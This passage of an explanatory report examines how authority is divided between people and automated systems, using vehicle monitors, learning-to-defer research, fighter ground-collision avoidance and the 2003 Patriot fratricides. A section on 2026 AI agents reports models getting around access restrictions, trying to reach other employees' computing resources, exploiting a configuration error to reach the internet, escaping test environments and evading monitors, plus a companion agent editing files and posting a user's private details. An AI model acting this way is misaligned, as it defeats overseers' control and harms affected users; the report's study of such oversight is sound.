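Suppose that a wrong decision about a gearbox costs 50 units and that waiting for a mechanic costs 1. Multiplying each error rate by 50 gives the expected losses:

| Case | Monitor's error rate | Mechanic's error rate | Monitor's expected loss | Mechanic's expected loss plus delay | Better choice |
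|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear vibration reading | 1% | 3% | 0.5 | 2.5 | Monitor |
| Missing vibration reading | 20% | 3% | 10 | 2.5 | Mechanic |
| Wear too faint for either to judge well | 20% | 19% | 10 | 10.5 | Monitor |

In the last case, neither the machine nor the mechanic is good enough. Leaving the decision to the mechanic would mostly shift the blame to her, so the unit should look for a third option, such as opening the gearbox or taking another vehicle.

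The simplest deferral systems hand a person every case in which the machine's confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 85%. Such a system would send the mechanic both the faint wear and the missing reading, because it ignores what she is good at. Researchers have therefore tried to train systems on people's errors as well as the machine's, a method known as learning to defer.

In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a model that could either decide a case or pass it to a simulated person. The model was penalised for its own errors when it decided and for the person's errors when it passed the case on, and the designer could add a penalty for each case passed on. Training reduced the total penalty, so the model came to specialise in the cases where it did better than the person.

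Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treated "defer" as one more answer the model could give. A training algorithm has difficulty minimising a plain count of mistakes, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count the same, so they replaced the count with a smoother penalty. They proved that minimising this penalty leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. If all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the person, that rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the machine.

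To train a monitor this way, the army would need records of the sensor readings, the mechanic's opinion and what was actually inside the gearbox. Mechanics do not examine every vehicle, so many opinions would be missing. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025), developed a method that works when opinions are missing and lets the designer control how much work goes to each person.

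### Where deferral fails

An overconfident machine keeps cases it should pass on. Suppose the monitor reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, and the mechanic is wrong on 2% of the same cases. At the reported confidence, the monitor's expected loss is 0.5 units, below the mechanic's 2 units (including the delay), so the monitor decides. But the monitor's true expected loss is 2.5 units, so the case should have gone to the mechanic.

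Overconfidence is especially likely in unfamiliar conditions. A monitor trained in a mild climate may report high confidence on its first freezing morning, because nothing in its training data linked cold to bad readings. Engineers can add a separate check that refers any reading outside the range of the training data to a person, but it won't catch an unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings. The learned rule can also go out of date if the mechanic whose opinions it was trained on moves to another unit.

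An enemy might also exploit the rule. Montreuil and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) that small, deliberate changes to the input can send a case to the wrong decision-maker, and proposed a training method to resist this.

People can also receive more cases than they can handle. A freezing morning could leave the monitor with low confidence about all twelve vehicles when the mechanic has time to inspect only four before they leave. If she hurries through all twelve, her usual error rate no longer applies. The unit should instead give her the four cases where her judgement would reduce the expected loss most, which may not be the four with the lowest confidence. It also has to decide in advance what happens to the other eight, because referring them to her would leave them undecided.

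### Do people and machines decide better together?

Deferral gives each case to one decision-maker, but more often the machine gives advice on every case and a person makes the final choice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about current AI models.

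On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as the vehicle crew does. In tasks such as writing or making images, people with AI did better than the better of the two alone by an average of 0.19, though this could have been due to chance.

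The results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
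| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice. Explanations and confidence figures, which many designers add to help people decide whether to follow the AI, had no significant effect on average.

Comparison with the better of the two, person or machine, is demanding because an army may not know in advance which is better. If it has legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved, the comparison with people alone matters more. The effects also varied widely between experiments. Even so, a crew that overrules a very accurate monitor may well make its decisions worse, unless it has information the monitor lacks.

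In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few experiments this was far from statistically significant.

Later medical trials fit this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those with just their usual resources. Yet GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

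A Swedish breast-screening trial used AI to direct radiologists' attention instead. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the trial, which involved more than 105,000 women, AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and also marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. False alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5%. The results don't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of marking them, but they show that dividing the work this way can both save time and find more cancers.

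### When no time remains: ground-collision avoidance in fighters

Sometimes there is no time to consult anyone. A fighter pilot may fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground after becoming disoriented, or after losing consciousness in a tight turn as acceleration drains blood from the brain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) cites research that found pilots who lose consciousness like this are incapacitated for 28 seconds in total.

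A warning can work if the aircraft is high enough. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before another pilot's repeated radio calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). If he had been flying lower, he would have hit the ground before waking. Earlier cockpit systems that relied mainly on warnings did not solve the problem. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that they were prone to false alarms, and that even a conscious pilot might misread the warning or pull up incorrectly.

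The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014, continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it takes control for a few seconds to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

Pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unwanted automatic pull-up, which they call a nuisance activation, could spoil an attack or expose them to enemy fire. To find out how long the system had to wait before pulling up, testers had pilots dive towards terrain and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

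The nuisance budget is the time between the point where pilots would no longer object to a pull-up and the last point where one could still clear the ground. Suppose alert pilots in a certain dive always pull up at least 5.5 seconds before impact, and the aircraft can still clear the ground by pulling up at 4 seconds. The system then has 1.5 seconds in which to act. It also has to pull hard, because a pilot who could have waited longer and pulled harder will regard a gentle recovery as unnecessary.

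The cost rule helps explain why waiting works. Ten seconds before impact, most pilots in a dive are about to pull up themselves, so *p*, the chance that intervention is necessary, is low. By the last moment, nearly every pilot who was going to pull up has done so, and *p* is close to 1. With a worn gearbox there is no such moment, because by the time the crew is certain that it must intervene, the gearbox has usually broken down.

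The designers of GCAS ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last can prevent more crashes because pilots can switch off a system that impedes them. A system that prevented 98% of crashes but was on for only half of flights would prevent about 49%, while one that prevented 90% and was on for 95% of flights would prevent about 86%. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* explains that the first principle also means the system does not intervene if it cannot verify its own sensors. This leaves the decision with the pilot, so the system would not protect a pilot who is unconscious.

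Pilots insisted on having final authority, so the early test team let them override a recovery at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes project manager Mark Skoog as saying that over rough terrain, even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum safe height. A disoriented pilot is likely to make that mistake.

Lockheed Martin describes a pilot override in the system now in service, but Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* reports that the system locks the controls during a recovery. Both could be true if ordinary stick movements have no effect during a recovery but a separate, deliberate command cancels it. Such an override would preserve the pilot's authority without letting a confused reflex interrupt the recovery.

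Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, reports that tests completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If these pull-ups had been independent and typical of real emergencies, they would support a claim that the system fails less than 0.18% of the time. But test pilots had set them up, and the tests could not measure how often the system would pull up unnecessarily in ordinary flying.

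Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because the page is older. Some of these pilots might have survived without the system. One student, for example, regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and pulled harder himself. Comparing crash rates per flight hour with and without the system would give better evidence than counting saves.

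Money seems to have mattered more than lives in getting the system approved. NLR says cost savings finally won the approval, and Air Combat Command cites an estimate that each dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft. In the cost rule, *L* was large enough even without counting the pilots' lives.

**Pilots' trust.** The system had been in development since at least 1983, and ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reports that it met "fierce resistance" from pilots. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to win their trust. The pilots also valued having seen the system work, and the recovery was the same manoeuvre they had learned in training. Two arrows on the cockpit display move towards each other as a pull-up approaches, so that pilots can anticipate it. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought a single mistake would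 probably make pilots switch such a system off.

Test pilots are an unusual group, and these had helped develop the system. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots in ordinary service during the system's early years. They found that these pilots generally trusted it too, partly because it had saved lives, but that the arrows could change how pilots flew. Lyons and colleagues had worried about this, because a pilot who can see exactly how much room is left may fly lower or more aggressively, which would undo some of the safety gained.

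Auto-GCAS is spreading to other aircraft. The F-35 has had it since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more types, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Israel has ordered it for its F-16s. Installation on Taiwan's older F-16s has been delayed because their flight controls are partly analogue. One of them crashed into the sea in January 2026 before receiving the system. A former instructor told NOWnews that people should not simply blame the system's absence, because it relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

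An army could copy parts of this design for its vehicles, including the test of how late people want the machine to act and the display that shows when it is about to act. The machine's authority to act is harder to copy, because Auto-GCAS has one manoeuvre, which takes seconds and is almost always better than hitting the ground. Sparrow and colleagues point out that engineers can test systems based on simple thresholds by ordinary methods, and an automatic engine shutdown might be just as simple to build. But the monitor would also have to detect whether anyone was shooting at the vehicle, which gearbox readings cannot show.

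## How should a system's authority change after a failure?

Before the gearbox seized, the crew drove whenever the monitor reported the vehicle fit. Someone now has to decide whether that should continue while mechanics look for the cause. If nothing changes, the same error could strand other crews, but switching the monitor off would also remove its engine warnings, which may still be reliable. The unit has several options between these two.

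| Change | What it means for the monitor | When it suits the fault | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withdraw it** | Nobody uses its reports | Its errors are dangerous and nobody can tell when they will occur | Crews lose its correct warnings too |
| **Limit it to advice** | It reports, but a person makes each decision | People have another way to check its reports | More work for mechanics |
| **Require approval** | It prepares an action, such as an engine shutdown, and a person must release it | It measures well but chooses badly | Delay, and approval out of habit |
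| **Narrow its tasks** | It judges engines but not gearboxes | The fault has clear limits | Gearboxes need another check |
| **Add monitoring** | It decides as before, while a second system looks for errors | Errors are rare, and someone can stop them in time | More false alarms |

How a system's authority should change depends first on the cause of the failure. If a sensor worked loose, the unit can stop using gearbox reports from vehicles with a flat vibration signal and keep using the rest. If a rule allowed too much risk, a person should approve risky drives until someone changes the rule. While the cause is unknown, nobody can tell which tasks are safe, so narrowing the system's tasks would be guesswork.

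The right change in authority also depends on how many vehicles share the fault. Suppose twelve vehicles each have a monitor with a 1% chance of giving a wrong report on any day. If the causes are independent, such as loose cables, two or more monitors will be wrong on the same day only about once in 160 days. If the cause is a software error that appears on one freezing morning in every 100 days, the average number of wrong reports is the same, but all twelve monitors are wrong on the same day. Retraining may be enough for a mechanic who misreads a gauge, because she affects only the vehicles she inspects, whereas the software error is in every vehicle, including those that have never broken down.

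*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Wrong readings from a sensor led its flight-control software to push two aircraft into repeated dives, and both crashed within months of each other. The worldwide fleet then stayed on the ground for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion. If only the aircraft with bad sensors had been grounded, the rest would have kept flying with the same software, and another bad reading could have caused the same failure.

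### What withdrawal costs

Withdrawing a faulty system makes people safer only if they have something better to use instead. Suppose the damaged monitor still detects 60% of worn gearboxes. A mechanic detects 95% of the worn gearboxes she opens, but has time to open only four of the twelve each morning. If the unit switches the monitor off and she picks four at random, she will find about 32% of the worn ones. If the unit keeps the monitor in an advisory role and she opens four of the gearboxes it reports as fit, the monitor and her inspections combined will detect about 73%.

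These figures assume that the unit drives all twelve vehicles either way. It could leave the eight unchecked ones in the yard, but then other units would have to do without them. The 95% may also be too high, because a mechanic who has relied on the monitor for three years has had little practice at finding wear herself. If she detects only 70% of the worn gearboxes in the vehicles she checks, she would find 23% of all the worn gearboxes after withdrawal.

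### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The US Army faced this decision after its Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely.

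Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it advised crews against using automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed that mode against ballistic missiles, which left too little time for manual control. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq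 was known to have.

The Patriot crew could check very little. They sent a radio signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The lack of a reply was hardly independent evidence of a threat, although it seemed to confirm one, because it was already one of the software's criteria. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

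The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. If the crew had a minute, waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that this crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Replacing the crew would therefore not have removed the danger, because other crews had learned the same habits.

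Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. They wanted a second look before Patriot fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18, and the missile killed the pilot.

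Hawley says the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The standby rule had left the last step before firing to a person, but the director did not realise that his order would complete that step. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias.

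The Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but there was often too little time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile, and Hawley says the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the lost protection would have caused.

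That protection had been valuable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. However, two of the eleven engagements by US batteries, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the loss rate was only about one per 20,000 sorties, but Patriot had rarely fired. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

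After the first loss, the Army could have required approval to fire at anti-radiation missiles and left Patriot automatic against ballistic missiles. This narrower restriction might have seemed a better match for the cause of that loss, and it would have kept most of the protection, but it would not have saved the F-18, which was shot down because of a false detection of a ballistic missile. The two classification errors were different, but in both cases the crews had neither the information nor the training to question the system.

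### Were the crews prepared for more control?

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, but the operators had lost some of the skills they would need. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied" as a result.

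Hawley led the Army's study of the human causes. His 2007 report quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Crews had practised routines until they could perform them quickly, but had prepared little for ambiguous cases. Earlier tests had revealed the classification problems, but this information had not reached operator training.

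The Army then developed new software and a new command centre, and tested them with soldiers in 2006. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. While the test was being prepared, Hawley's team had warned that soldiers were completing the training events without reaching the required standard. The later request to release the software mostly left these problems out. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still reported for 2010 that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training.

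By 2017, Hawley saw some progress. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight to firing decisions, and taught trainees how to question its classifications. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever formal authority the crew has.

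Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and recommended many of the training changes himself, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the Army did enough, but the test office's finding supports him. He does not want people to approve every shot. He argues that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

### Pauses and restarts of AI agents in 2026

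AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it got around restrictions on what it could access, in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI withdrew access to the model.

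Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions, because each action can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

To check the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

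This resembles loosening a sensor on purpose to see whether a repaired monitor notices. It is weaker evidence, though, because the model does not always act the same way twice and OpenAI published no counts. OpenAI rated the severity of the missed actions itself, and its account mentions no outside check. In one of those actions, the model tried and failed to reach other employees' computing resources. A failed attempt does little harm, but it may show that the model would try again.

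OpenAI made wider cuts in August, after a July incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

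Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with internet access. OpenAI assessed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume, and applied the strictest controls to Astra. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

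Under the new monitoring rules, staff are expected to pause the activity again if an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when uncertain is a sensible default for a training run, where the main harm is delay. For a Patriot battery facing a real missile, 30 minutes would be far too long, and a pause could be fatal.

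In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

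OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A determined agent might still find a harder route. But the test uncovered faults before training restarted, which makes it much better evidence than a promise to be careful.

Outside reviewers had checked part of the system, but not the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said on 22 October that they had not verified this. The next day, OpenAI announced that it had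 restarted training three weeks earlier.

OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such notices need to be quick, because an organisation that doesn't know an agent entered its systems has no reason to investigate. Restricting the agent afterwards does not undo what it has already read or changed.

### Cutting an agent to read-only access

A single user can also reduce an agent's authority. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One woman's agent modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. She changed its permissions to read-only, so it could still see her files but not edit them.

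Read-only access matched the fault well, because she kept whatever help the agent could give by reading and did not have to work out why it had changed the files. But it would not prevent every kind of harm. Another participant's agent revealed her occupation in a forum post, which required only access to private information and the ability to publish it. To prevent that, the participant would have to restrict what the agent could read or where it could post.

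Feng and colleagues also examined the code of twelve open-source projects and found that code enforced some limits, while others relied only on written instructions to the model. One assistant's code holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another assistant is instructed to stop without notifying the user if it starts by mistake, but its code doesn't enforce this. The difference matters after a failure because an agent that has just ignored one instruction may ignore the next. The researchers did not independently verify how the participants' own restrictions worked, and a sample of ten enthusiasts is not enough to establish how most users respond to failures.

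### Returning authority in stages

Once mechanics have repaired the vehicle monitor, the unit could restore its authority all at once or in stages. A staged return might look like this:

| Stage | What the monitor may do | Test for entering the stage | Trigger for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Silent trial** | Records reports that crews do not see | Mechanics have found the cause and reproduced the failure | The old fault returns |
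| **2. Advice** | Shows its reports, but a mechanic clears each vehicle | It detects worn gearboxes that instructors have planted, including in the cold | It misses a planted fault |
| **3. Limited decisions** | Clears vehicles for short drives near the workshop | It completes the agreed number of trials without a failure | A gearbox fails after a "fit" report |
| **4. Wider decisions** | Clears vehicles for any conditions covered by its tests | It passes on long roads and freezing mornings, and crews have practised working without it | A gearbox fails, or a software update changes how it judges gearboxes |

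One named person should decide each move to a higher stage and record the reasons. The unit's maintenance officer would be better than the developer, who wants to sell the monitor, or a commander who needs twelve vehicles by morning. If a committee is responsible, each member can assume that another has checked the evidence. The officer also needs the authority to refuse, and a deputy to cover while she sleeps.

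The triggers involve the same trade-off as an alarm threshold. Suppose a good monitor's "fit" reports are wrong once in 1,000 drives and a poor one's are wrong once in 100. If a single failure in 299 drives sends a monitor back a stage, the poor monitor will be sent back 95% of the time and the good one 26% of the time. Requiring a second failure lowers those figures to 80% and about 4%. A strict trigger makes sense when a failure could kill someone and going back a stage has few drawbacks. If the failure came from shared software, the officer should send the whole fleet back a stage.

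Recommendations drawn from accidents provide some support for this approach. Hawley argues that crews should build trust in increments, learning when they can rely on a system and when it needs more scrutiny. Christianson and colleagues recommend introducing military AI gradually through training, and monitoring its operators as well as the machine. But neither source reports an experiment that compared a staged return with an immediate one.

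Staging also has drawbacks. A monitor can do well at Stage 2 because mechanics catch its mistakes, so its success there shows little about what will happen when they stop checking. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match actual use. Each stage also delays the return of a system that may be protecting people. A temporary limit can also become permanent. In 2017, fourteen years after the F-18 was lost, the Air Force still kept the authority to approve Patriot's shots. If each stage had a review date, someone would at least have to justify keeping it.

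### Letting control shift automatically

Adaptive allocation automatically changes how work is divided between people and machines while they work. For example, the vehicle's software could take over more tasks when the driver is overloaded and hand some back when she has time. These changes happen within seconds, whereas a maintenance officer might take days to review the evidence for the next stage.

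Some experiments support the idea. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do a simulated flying task while automation monitored the engines. Participants were poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some of them then took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they detected significantly more of its failures. This worked even when everyone took over at a fixed time, so the benefit may have come from the practice rather than its timing, and an army could get the same benefit by having people take over on a simple schedule.

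Timing did matter in an experiment by Wilson and Russell (2007). They used bodily signals to estimate the mental workload of people controlling simulated drones, and helped them when it seemed high. This improved performance more than helping at random times did. Neither experiment tested how to restore authority to a machine that had recently failed.

Research on AI agents offers more indirect support. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 papers and concluded that an agent's autonomy should vary with the risk and the phase of the task. One paper suggested that agents should lead when introducing goals and people should lead during later revisions. Another found that people trusted an agent less when it had more autonomy in morally significant decisions. But Zhu and colleagues want people and agents to negotiate control, with people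 able to override the agent at any point, which is different from letting software reassign control.

They also advise designers to keep an agent's behaviour consistent, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. Adaptive allocation makes consistency harder, since the same warning may mean at one moment that the system recommends stopping and at the next that it is already stopping. The tactical director's order was fatal partly because he did not have the batteries' current mode in mind, even though that mode had not changed automatically.

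A heavy workload can be a bad reason to give a machine more authority. When a driver is overloaded because she is under fire, an adaptive system might let the monitor shut down the engine without her approval. But stopping then could kill the crew, and she would have the least time to notice a mistake. The software that detects overload can also fail, and if nobody chose to transfer control, it is harder to say who should be held responsible for the result.

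Staged return and adaptive allocation can be combined if automatic changes only reduce the machine's authority. The monitor could stop clearing vehicles as soon as it loses its vibration reading, but only the maintenance officer could let it start again. Hawley warns that people are slow to take back control when something unusual happens, so even a reduction in authority should not suddenly hand the driver a task she cannot manage. If the monitor loses its readings on the road, it could leave the engine running, show her which checks have stopped, and let her decide where to pull over.
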